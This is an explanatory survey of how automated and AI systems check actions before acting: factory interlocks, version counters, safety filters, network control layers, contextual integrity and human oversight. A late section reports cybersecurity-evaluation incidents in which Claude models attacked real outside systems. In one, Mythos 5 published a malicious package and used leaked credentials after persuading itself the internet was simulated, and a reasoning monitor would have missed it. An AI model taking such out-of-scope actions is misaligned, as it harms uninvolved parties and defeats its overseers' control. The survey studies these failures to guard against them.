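The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often failures happen. If operators paused a line once an hour at random, a pause would fall within a 10 ms interval in about one restart in 360,000. The true rate could be higher, since jams and restarts may happen at the same times. Fernandez accepts that split systems are useful where a high probability of being right is enough.

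An atomic check can cover only state that the system itself stores, and this limit matters more in a factory than in a database. A controller can check its own "paused" setting and start the motor in one step, but it can't do the same with the position of an operator's hand, because that information comes from a sensor whose reading may be late or wrong.

### Approvals that expire

A checker that can't settle a case may escalate it, which means suspending the action until a person or another system resolves it. Escalation can take minutes or days, so the facts have more time to change. Fernandez shows that the same proof applies to the supervisor's answer. The system records the request in one state but carries out the approved action in whatever state holds when the approval arrives, so it has to check the conditions again at that point, in the same step as the action.

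Suppose the planner asks at 10:00 for permission to restart the belt, an operator pauses the line at 10:03, and a supervisor who is looking at the original request approves it at 10:05. The approval should not override the pause. Similarly, a reviewer may approve a driver's suspension in the afternoon for the platform to apply overnight. If the driver sends proof of a road closure that evening, the software should return the case to the reviewer before switching off the account.

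D'Agati and colleagues used an event log from a factory workshop to estimate how often a machine changes state before a decision about it takes effect. When the decision took effect within a minute, the machine had changed state in fewer than 1% of cases, or 14% if the decision was made just as the machine became idle. After an hour, it had changed state in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on how the workshop timed its decisions. These figures come from a single workshop, but they suggest that waiting for a person is far more likely than slow software to leave a decision out of date.

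Language models that approve actions also take time to answer. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this delay in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a service that assigns computing jobs. When they retested initially correct approvals eight simulator steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct, depending on the system.

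Their remedy gives each approval an estimated lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

For example, suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. It is losing 6%, and the loss has been changing by about one percentage point per step. The approval lasts (10 − 6) ÷ 1 = 4 steps. If the system can't act until eight steps have passed, the approval will have expired, so the system discards it and uses a fallback.

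With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from blocking actions that would have been fine, since the rate covers only the actions that the rule let through. Shraga and colleagues examined this possibility more closely in the sensor network, where the rule eliminated expired approvals without lowering average performance. The main experiment used a perfect checker instead of a language model, to separate the effect of delay from mistakes in the original judgment.

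The rule assumes that recent changes help predict the next few steps. This is reasonable for packet loss, but an operator's pause comes without warning. A line that has run steadily for hours would appear to justify a long-lasting approval until somebody pauses it.

### Experiments with a late pause

Since nobody can predict the pause, the position of the last check matters. D'Agati and colleagues built a system to test this. Each command carries the conditions it relies on and a time limit. When the command arrives, a program called XAIR compares these with a stored copy of the factory's state, and a gateway repeats the comparison just before releasing the command.

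The researchers ran the system in six arrangements: on one server, on the same server with parts reserved for each program, in separate containers with an artificial network delay, across a local wireless network, across a long-distance connection, and on small embedded boards. They also tested it with OpenPLC, open-source software that does the work of an industrial controller.

In the simplest test, an operator paused the line after the planner had prepared a restart but before the gateway released it. Two baselines, one with no check and one that checked only the command's age, released every outdated restart. Every method that compared the conditions with the current state blocked them all. But if the planner left "the line is not paused" off its list of conditions, XAIR released the restart after every pause. Requiring that condition for every restart fixed the problem, so the plant's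 engineers should write the essential conditions themselves rather than rely on the planner to list them.

The next test moved the pause closer to the moment the command took effect. The machine controller held the true state of the line and carried out commands in a 10 ms cycle, while XAIR worked from a copy that lagged slightly behind. In the container arrangement, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 ms after the planner submitted the command. The corresponding range was 20 to 40 ms on the local network and 160 to 200 ms on the long-distance connection, where 200 ms was the longest delay tested.

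They then had the controller make a final check in the same cycle that starts the belt, and compared two versions of it. An *interlock* tests whether the line is running now. A *version check* tests whether the line's state has changed at all since XAIR read it. The results below are from the container arrangement.

| Last check | Restarts while the line was paused | Restarts after a pause that the operator had undone |
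|---|---|---|
| Stored copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version check in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The last column describes an operator who pauses the line and then sets it running again before the old restart command arrives. The interlock detects no problem, but the version check uses a counter that goes up with each change. If XAIR read version 41, the pause raises the counter to 42 and the resumption raises it to 43, so the controller refuses a command that expects 41. The plant has to decide whether the controller should refuse in this case. The operator may have cleared the jam and be happy for the belt to start, or may have changed something that the plan didn't account for.

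Version checks can also block good commands. If the counter goes up whenever anything in the factory changes, a temperature reading from another machine can cancel a restart. D'Agati and colleagues compared three rules for advancing the counter, using the stored copy.

| The counter advances when | Valid commands blocked: 100 unrelated updates a second | Valid commands blocked: pressure varies but stays within its limit |
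|---|---|---|
| Anything changes | 64% | 37% |
| A value that the command depends on changes | 0% | 37% |
| A condition becomes true or false | 0% | 0% |

The share of commands blocked is roughly the number of updates per second multiplied by the time between reading the version and comparing it. With 20 unrelated updates a second, the "anything changes" rule blocked 12% of valid commands, which implies an interval of about 6 ms (20 × 0.006 = 0.12). Slower equipment has a longer interval, so it blocks more commands.

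Tracking whether each condition is true avoids these mistakes but takes more work, because the store must re-evaluate the affected conditions after every update. With 10,000 conditions registered, the store could apply only 5 to 11 updates a second, so the copy fell far behind.

The same choice arises inside the controller. When the controller had three other fast-changing variables and used one counter for all of them and the line's state, between 37% and 100% of valid restarts failed, depending on how fast the variables changed. With a counter for the line's state alone, none of 800 valid restarts failed at any speed.

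On one processor core of a small embedded board, XAIR checked 148 to 168 requests a second, each taking about 6 ms. That is fast enough for occasional commands such as restarts, but too slow for adjusting a motor every few milliseconds.

These results come from prototypes and do not certify physical safety. The controllers were software, and the "effect" in the OpenPLC test was a changed number in memory rather than a moving belt. The researchers chose when to press pause, so 567 in 1,100 can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a factory. D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros for the controller's own checks follow from the design. By measuring, they learned how long a check on a copy leaves the belt unprotected.

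The guarantee also depends on the counter never repeating a number while an old command could still use it, but the counter in the OpenPLC program went back to zero at every restart and ran out of numbers after about 327 seconds. Even a perfect version check establishes only that the declared conditions still hold, so separate safety equipment is still needed for certified stops and limits on force.

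### Backup controllers and safety filters

When the controller refuses a restart, the belt stays still, and usually nobody is in danger. But a moving vehicle keeps moving while the software decides what to do. Such a system needs a *fallback*, a behaviour it adopts when it refuses an action or when its normal controller may be unreliable.

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, with a simple backup whose behaviour engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a formula, which in words is:

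command sent = the capable controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, a state is safe only if the backup could still recover from it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an algorithm that tests this by simulating one step under the capable controller's command, then a fixed number of steps under the backup. It allows the command only if the simulated system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep it indefinitely.

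Consider a cart that carries parts towards a closed gate in the factory. It travels at *v* = 2 metres per second and can brake at *b* = 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*b* = 4/4 = 1 metre. If *d* is the distance to the gate, the spare distance is:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

The cart can stop in time as long as *h* ≥ 0. A Simplex module that runs every tenth of a second would let the planner drive until the cart was less than 1.2 metres from the gate. The module would then switch to the backup, which brakes hard, because another tenth of a second at full speed would take the cart 0.2 metres closer and leave less than the metre it needs to stop.

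A *safety filter* intervenes more gradually. It leaves the planner in charge but changes any command that would use up the spare distance too quickly. A common version uses a *barrier condition*:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

This says that *h* may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to how much of it is left. Engineers choose *α*, and a smaller value makes the filter more cautious. For the cart, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration *a*:

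*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *α* = 1 per second and the cart still travelling at 2 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the gate | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | Speed up |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 m/s² | Keep its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | Brake at half strength or harder |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | Brake at full strength |

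If the planner commands zero acceleration at 2 metres, the filter changes the command to gentle braking. In practice, the filter would start braking earlier, so the cart would be moving more slowly at that point.

The execution gap also affects the filter. If the distance reading is a tenth of a second old, the cart is 0.2 metres closer to the gate than the filter calculates. When the reading shows 1 metre, the true distance is 0.8 metres, and full braking comes too late. Engineers therefore have to multiply the longest possible delay by the speed and subtract the result from the spare distance.

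Both designs have weaknesses. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter may switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery. There may also be no command that satisfies all the filter's constraints, or the filter may take too long to compute one. Simplex avoids this computation, but engineers must know which states the backup can recover from. If they underestimate that set of states, the module takes control away from the capable controller too early. If they overestimate it, the module may switch too late for the backup to recover.

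Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating the recoverable region in detail beforehand and giving the module several backup controllers to choose from. They tested the design in simulations and on a real wheeled robot that followed a path under a controller trained to imitate examples. The module kept the robot safe when they introduced faults. Its decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which was under 10% of the time available in each cycle.

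A backup still can't save a system that starts in a state where recovery is impossible. Li and colleagues found in their survey that safety guarantees often hold only from certain starting conditions. The cart's planner must hand control to the backup while *h* is still positive.

### When refusing is dangerous

A system that blocks every doubtful command could also block the command to stop. D'Agati and colleagues therefore treat stops differently in XAIR. It refuses a restart if it can't reach the stored state, but it lets a supervisor's stop command through without checking any conditions. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and go straight to the safety equipment.

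A stop must also cancel pending restarts. In one test, the researchers sent a stop while a restart was waiting for its last check, and the restart still went ahead in 238 of 330 trials. After they had XAIR record the time of each stop and refuse any restart of the same machine issued before it, no restart went ahead after a stop in 330 trials.

Stopping is not always safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. Most safety software for language models can only detect and block dangerous outputs, which in this case would cause the crash. Pandya and colleagues argue that such software needs the three parts of a safety filter: a monitor that predicts danger, a fallback policy that chooses a safer action, and a rule for when to intervene.

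Their monitor estimates how close the system would come to failure if it did everything possible to avoid it. For the cart, this is the spare distance *h*, since braking hard is the best it can do. A negative value means failure is already unavoidable, so the monitor has to act before *h* falls below zero. They trained such monitors and fallbacks for simulated driving, online shopping and advice to drivers, and tested them without real cars or real money. The monitors predicted harm more accurately than existing monitors that classify text, and the corrected systems balanced safety and task completion better than systems that only refused.

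An electricity grid has no simple "off" position either, because generation has to match demand continuously. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a small grid in which attackers had taken over some of the devices that report measurements. Security software responded by limiting which remote commands the generators would accept. Over 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of demand, the grid violated an operating constraint 15, 18 and 23 times with the limits in place, and never when the same commands were sent without them. At the highest demand, the violations were surpluses of power, and each involved at least one generator that had fallen back to local control.

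Delay also did harm. When Lotto and colleagues increased the time needed to authorise ordinary commands from 0.1–0.2 seconds to 0.4–0.6 seconds, the grid's frequency strayed about 50% further from normal on average and took 0.23 seconds to settle instead of 0.08. The frequency stayed within its hard limits, but the time taken by a thorough check clearly makes the grid less stable.

They propose several intermediate responses between full access and complete isolation. For example, the software could keep showing operators a suspicious sensor's readings but stop automatic control from using them. The software would choose a response by weighing the remaining risk of attack against the harm the restriction might cause. Their simulation supports their account of the problem better than it supports their solution. Estimating the immediate harm of a restriction never changed the software's choice.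 Adding an estimate of how the grid would respond over the next few seconds changed 92 of 8,000 choices. Of those 92, the grid came under less stress in 40 cases and more in 49.

A platform that escalates a driver's case also has to choose a fallback. Keeping the account open may expose passengers to a dangerous driver, while blocking it until a reviewer is free costs the driver money. A block is not neutral even if the platform calls it a "hold", since the Dutch authority's finding against Uber also covered temporary deactivations. If the platform suspects fare fraud, it could let the driver keep working and withhold only the disputed part of the fare, because a mistake about money is easy to correct. For an allegation of violence, it would need a reviewer on call at all hours.

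Every escalation therefore needs a time limit and a decision made in advance about what happens if nobody answers. The conveyor can wait all night for permission to restart. The cart is 3 metres from the gate and travelling at 2 metres per second, so it has only one second before it must brake at full strength. Asking a human for help is useful only if the cart slows down while it waits. Whether the people who answer notice errors is a separate problem.

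### Control loops that share resources

So far, one planner has proposed one action at a time. In larger systems, many controllers work at once, and a decision by one can undermine another's assumptions. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a hypothetical mobile phone network with three controllers. One saves energy, one provides enough capacity for expected traffic, and one maintains service quality.

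Suppose a mast has three carriers, the radio channels that serve phones, and each can handle 100 units of traffic. Current demand is 150 units. The energy controller decides to switch off carrier X, which leaves a capacity of 200. Before it does so, the capacity controller forecasts that demand will rise to 250 and asks for more resources. Both decisions are sensible by themselves. But if the energy controller goes ahead, the mast will be 50 units short. (The numbers are invented, but the conflict is the one in the paper.)

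Belter and Głąbowski propose an additional layer of software between the controllers and the network. Each controller's decision would come with its assumptions, such as "demand will stay below 200", and a list of what it depends on, such as carrier X. The layer would check these again before carrying out the decision. It could then respond in five ways:

- **Accept** the action if its assumptions hold and it conflicts with nothing else.
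- **Modify** it, for instance by reducing carrier X's power instead of switching it off.
- **Delay** it until the traffic peak has passed.
- **Reject** it if no safe change or delay is possible in the time available.
- **Roll back** an action that the network has already carried out, by switching carrier X on again.

The choice would depend on which controller has priority, how serious the conflict is, and whether the network can undo the action. In the example, maintaining service has priority over saving energy, so the layer reduces the carrier's power. The factory needs a similar ranking, with an operator's pause above any request from the planner. Rollback is less useful there, because stopping the belt again would not heal an injured hand. Rollback only partly helps a suspended driver, who gets the account back but not the missed fares.

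An extra layer doesn't remove the execution gap, because a controller can combine its check and its action into a single step only for state it holds itself. If restarting the conveyor depends on the line's state, held by the machine controller, and on the current production order, held by a different computer, the machine controller can ensure only that the line's state doesn't change between the check and the restart. D'Agati and colleagues note that closing the gap completely would require a transaction covering every computer involved, which their system doesn't provide.

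The checks also have to fit into the time available. In the open radio networks that Belter and Głąbowski discuss, the faster controllers have between 10 ms and 1 second to make a decision, check it and carry it out. A check that took 6 ms, as XAIR's did on a small board, would use more than half of a 10 ms cycle. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly, because *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. There are 45 pairs with 10 controllers and 4,950 with 100. Belter and Głąbowski suggest examining only controllers that depend on the same resources, and running slower analysis in the background.

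They have not yet built or tested the layer. Their paper presents a scenario and an initial model, and leaves the layer's speed and ability to handle large networks to future experiments. It also doesn't settle how to rank controllers whose goals aren't comparable, or how to identify the assumptions behind a neural network's decision. They suggest treating the conditions at the time of the decision as its assumptions until there is evidence about which ones matter. This is cautious, but it resembles advancing the counter whenever anything changes, a rule that blocked most of the valid restarts when the factory's data changed 100 times a second.

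## Letting an AI system judge the context itself

Engineers can list the conditions for restarting a conveyor because the planner has only a few commands and works in one place. An *agent* built on a general-purpose language model may read email, browse the web and run programs for its user, so it encounters situations that nobody listed. The single command "send an email" might confirm a lunch or dismiss an employee. One action can also take several forms, and a rule written for one form would miss the others. Wang points out that publishing data may appear as a typed command in one system, a software tool call in another, and a step in a remotely hosted session in a third.

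The alternative is to give a language model the facts and some principles, and let it judge whether an action is appropriate. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose using written rules to catch explicitly restricted actions and a language model to assess ambiguous ones. Their example is an agent that answers customers' emails and needs a person's approval once it has drafted a reply. In the log they give, a language model read the agent's records to decide whether the draft existed yet, which ordinary code could have checked more reliably. A model's judgment is more useful for a question like whether the draft promises something the company can't deliver. Cheng and colleagues have not tested their framework.

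### Contextual integrity

The best-developed account of what makes an act appropriate to its context comes from the study of privacy. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy depends on *contextual integrity*, meaning that information flows as the norms of a setting lead people to expect. Patients expect their doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with their employer. Five facts describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the terms on which the information passes, such as consent or a legal duty. Changing any of them can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

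Suppose an agent handles email for a ride-hailing platform and receives this request: "Please send me the March trip records for driver 4471."

| | The driver asks | A passenger asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the information | The platform | The platform |
| Recipient | The driver | The passenger |
| Subject | The driver | The driver |
| Type of information | Times and routes of trips | Times and routes of trips |
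| Transmission principle | The driver's right to see their own data | None that applies |
| Should the agent send the records? | Yes, after checking who is asking | No |

Whoever sends the email is the recipient of the information, so the agent has to establish who that is, and an email address is easy to fake. A rule to send trip records only to the driver would get this pair of cases right, but it would fail when the driver's lawyer wrote with the driver's signed consent. Passengers are also subjects of the records, which show where they live, so the agent may need to remove parts even from the driver's copy. It would be hard to write all of this down in advance for every kind of record a platform holds.

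*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) applies the same thinking to actions. Deleting an email may be routine or may destroy something important, depending on what the email contains and why the user wants it gone. The paper proposes having a model write a policy for each task as it arises, in a form that a person can check. For an action, the relevant facts become who is asking, who acts, who bears the effects, what the action is, and what authority covers it. An agent can comply when a driver who is going on holiday emails the platform to pause account 4471 until Monday, but it should at most open a complaint if an angry passenger sends the same request.

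Actions also vary in whether anyone can undo them, while a disclosure is nearly always permanent. Wang's system records whether an action is reversible and whether a human approver can stop it beforehand or only finds out about it later.

Nissenbaum recognised that custom isn't always right. A new flow of information may serve a setting's purposes better than the old one, and an established flow may be unjust. Agents add a further difficulty because people have had little time to settle what they expect from agents.

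### When an agent should break a rule

Sometimes an agent knows the rule perfectly well and should break it anyway. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, studied this in a simulated town whose inhabitants are characters controlled by language models. Before each decision, the model gives five scores from 1 to 100:

- the risk of being caught and punished;
- how far other people nearby are obeying the rule;
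- how strongly others would think that one ought to obey it;
- the benefit of breaking it;
- the *legitimacy* of breaking it.

The legitimacy score depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would work, and whether a lawful action would achieve the same result. This is a narrower use of the word than entitlement to power. Each character also has a threshold. If *ℓ* is the legitimacy score and *τ* the threshold, then:

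*ℓ* < *τ* ⇒ obey the rule

The model can therefore break the rule only if the legitimacy score reaches the threshold. If it does, the model weighs the other four before deciding whether to break the rule. One character, a cautious scientist, had a threshold of 65 and was in a café when its kitchen caught fire.

| Situation | Legitimacy score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No fire yet | 8 | Obey |
| Fire 2 tiles away | 91 | Cross on red and go the wrong way along a one-way street |
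| Fire 12 tiles away | 68 | Keep going the wrong way |
| Fire 15 tiles away | 42 | Return to the pavement and obey |

Yehia and colleagues ran three scenarios five times each, on four language models from 2024. In the first, eight characters had to escape the fire through a crossing with a red light. The second added traffic officers who told them to hold back. In the third, the characters were 15 minutes late for a meeting, and scripted jaywalkers crossed in front of them. The figures below are for GPT-4o. The ordinary agents used an earlier design without the five scores.

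| Measure | Full system | Without the threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Broke rules unrelated to the escape | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Copied the jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |

During the kitchen fire, characters using the full system chose to break the rules that stood in their way 81% of the time, compared with 12% for ordinary agents. Many ordinary agents kept chatting or queued at the red light. Their design rated events by importance but reserved the highest ratings for rare social events such as a break-up, so the fire scored about 29 out of 100.

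The threshold clearly helped, but the test was easier than it looks. The instructions for scoring legitimacy included a rule that other people's behaviour was no justification, and worked examples such as a fire two tiles away at a red light (92) and ordinary time pressure at a red light (12). The models were therefore nearly given the answers for the café and the jaywalkers, and the results show that they could apply a standard they were given. Obeying an officer always counted as success, even when the character's own score favoured escape, and no scenario included an officer who was wrong. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conflicting authorities or disputed emergencies.

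Some features suit a simulation of people better than a working system. The thresholds ranged from 40 to 75 according to personality, so with a score of 68 the scientist would keep going the wrong way while a pharmacist whose threshold was 70 would stop. A platform that treated drivers this way would decide similar cases differently. A conveyor planner also should not consider the risk of getting caught. Finally, the threshold was an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow, whereas a line of code could compare the score with the threshold every time.

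### Judging an action against a false context

The simulation always gave PAVE's characters an accurate report of the fire, but real agents aren't guaranteed accurate information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in tests of the company's Claude models, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The prompt also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

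| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, later realised it wasn't, and stopped |
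| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number, and then for money to buy one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. One of the systems that installed the package leaked its login details, and the model used them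 to enter a security company's database.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had certified the websites and partly because the clocks showed 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine.

In the notation used for the conveyor, the model evaluated *J*(*publish*, *ĉ*), where *ĉ* is the context it assumed, but the real context was *c*. Publishing was acceptable in *ĉ* but was an attack in *c*. The conveyor planner was right about the line when it decided, and the facts changed afterwards, whereas this model's assumption was already wrong when it decided, and the facts never changed. Another check just before the upload would not have helped if the same model had made it with the same assumption.

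The people who told the models there was no internet are partly to blame. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised that view and said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now also attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The evidence for this comes mostly from replaying the Mythos 5 incident. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of the pieces of evidence to be signs of a real system when they saw each piece alone. During the incident, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the system was real after only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and were not told they were in a simulation.

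In a second experiment, Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Since correcting the false belief changed the model's behavior so little, that belief can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the registry was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated registry.

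The model's commitment to its plan seems to have shaped its view of the context. Shortly after it settled on the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By its 250th action, out of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers should have been enough to stop, since nothing depended on finishing the exercise.

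Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Designers who rely on a model's judgment should therefore repeat the limits right before the model acts, not just at the start.

The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 had the facts about its target right but was wrong about its authority to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most replays.

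Using a second model to monitor the first may not solve the problem. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer given only the raw evidence might do better, as the separate copies did. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

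Newer models do better, but still perform poorly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because this time the models were correct when they said they were in a simulation.

A false context can come from an honest mistake in a prompt or from outsiders, who can distort an agent's judgment by planting text in the material it reads.

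### Failing the task or using judgment

One response is to leave the model less to judge. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft for the company's own models, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the code is supposed to guide models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how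 well models would follow it.

The main attraction of such a rule is that it works even if the model is wrong about its situation. Hunting for an email service that PyPI had forgotten to block is a workaround whether the registry is real or simulated. A model that followed the rule would have reported that it couldn't register, whatever it believed about the internet. Breaches are also easier to spot, because an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct what the model believed. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations makes a related case for agreeing on a few plain prohibitions now and filling in the details later, because society can't wait for a complete code.

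Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model. It contains a few absolute prohibitions and gives high priority to human oversight, but otherwise generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It argues that rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them where they no longer serve their purpose. Training a model on a narrow rule may also teach it something broader and worse, for instance that protecting itself from blame matters more than helping the person it is talking to. The café fire supports the first point, because an agent that could never depart from a traffic rule would wait at the red light.

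The constitution also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 repeatedly reached that conclusion, so stating a principle clearly doesn't ensure that a model will apply it. Microsoft's rule could fail in a similar way if a model judged that its actions didn't count as a workaround.

For actions that could seriously harm outsiders, the incidents support using firm rules, backed by checks outside the model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Judgment can still be useful within those limits if a model may refuse an action the rules allow but may not take one they forbid. If the camera showed a ladder leaning against the belt, the conveyor planner could then decline a restart that had passed every check. But it could not restart a paused line,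 even if it concluded that somebody had pressed the button by accident. Designers would have to write exceptions for emergencies in advance, and in an emergency that nobody foresaw, the agent would sometimes obey a rule it should have broken.

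## Giving human supervisors control they can use

Some situations will always fall outside the rules, and designers usually send those cases to a person. Suppose the conveyor planner sends a restart request to an operator in a control room, who taps "approve". The screen shows that parts are waiting, but it doesn't show the cell around the belt. The approval makes nobody safer, because the operator had no way of knowing whether the cell was empty.

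### Four tasks and what they require

An organisation can give a supervisor four main tasks.

| Task | Suspending drivers | Restarting the conveyor | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A reviewer reads the case before the software suspends anyone | An operator confirms every restart | Enough time for every case, and evidence beyond the software's own conclusion |
| Watch and intervene | A manager watches suspensions as they happen and can halt them | An operator watches the belt and can stop it | Constant attention, and a stop that works before the harm occurs |
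| Review samples | An auditor re-examines 50 of yesterday's suspensions | An engineer checks last week's restarts | Access to the full evidence, and the power to change the software |
| Set limits | Managers let the software suspend drivers for a day at most | Engineers forbid restarts while the line is paused | Foresight, and software that enforces the limits |

Every supervisory task requires information, time, authority, skill and a working means to intervene, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A well-trained reviewer with the power to overrule the software still can't clear an honest driver if the file doesn't mention that the road was closed.

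A reviewer's rejection has to reach the part of the system that carries out the action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that a reviewer may be able to record a rejection without stopping the software. A platform could test this by having a reviewer reject a harmless trial case and checking that nothing happens to the account. Supervisors also need what Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a controller's capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goal, including how often it can intervene. An operator with a stop button may have enough capacity to supervise one conveyor, but probably not twelve.

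Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, suggest matching the AI's role to the risk. AI could handle routine work alone, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only advise where it is high. This is sensible, but people with the final say also need enough time and evidence to use it.

The organisation also has to decide what the supervisor is for, because the legal tests for human involvement don't specify this. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles besides correcting errors, including keeping a system running when it fails, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and providing accountability. A reviewer meant to catch mistakes needs the trip data, while one meant to treat drivers with respect needs time to talk to them.

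### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control came from debates about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two necessary conditions for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates these conditions for AI systems in general.

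The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, as a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity. A planner that restarts the belt whenever parts arrive tracks the manufacturer's interest in output, but not the operator's reason for pausing the line.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or works with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. The system's behaviour must be traceable to that understanding. If nobody at the factory or its supplier knew that the planner could restart a paused line, the system would fail this condition.

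Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. If a conveyor's controller always obeys the pause button, the conveyor responds to the operator's reasons even when nobody approves its restarts. Approving every restart does not make a conveyor responsive to the operator's reasons if the operator does so without seeing the cell.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for.

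| Property | What it could mean for the conveyor |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it | Engineers write down what the planner ought not to do, such as overruling a pause, as well as what it can't do |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the situation | "Paused" means the same thing to the planner and the operators |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | An operator who can't see the cell doesn't have to answer for whether it was empty |
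| Clear links connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible | Every restart leads back to the operator who approved it or the engineer who approved the rule |

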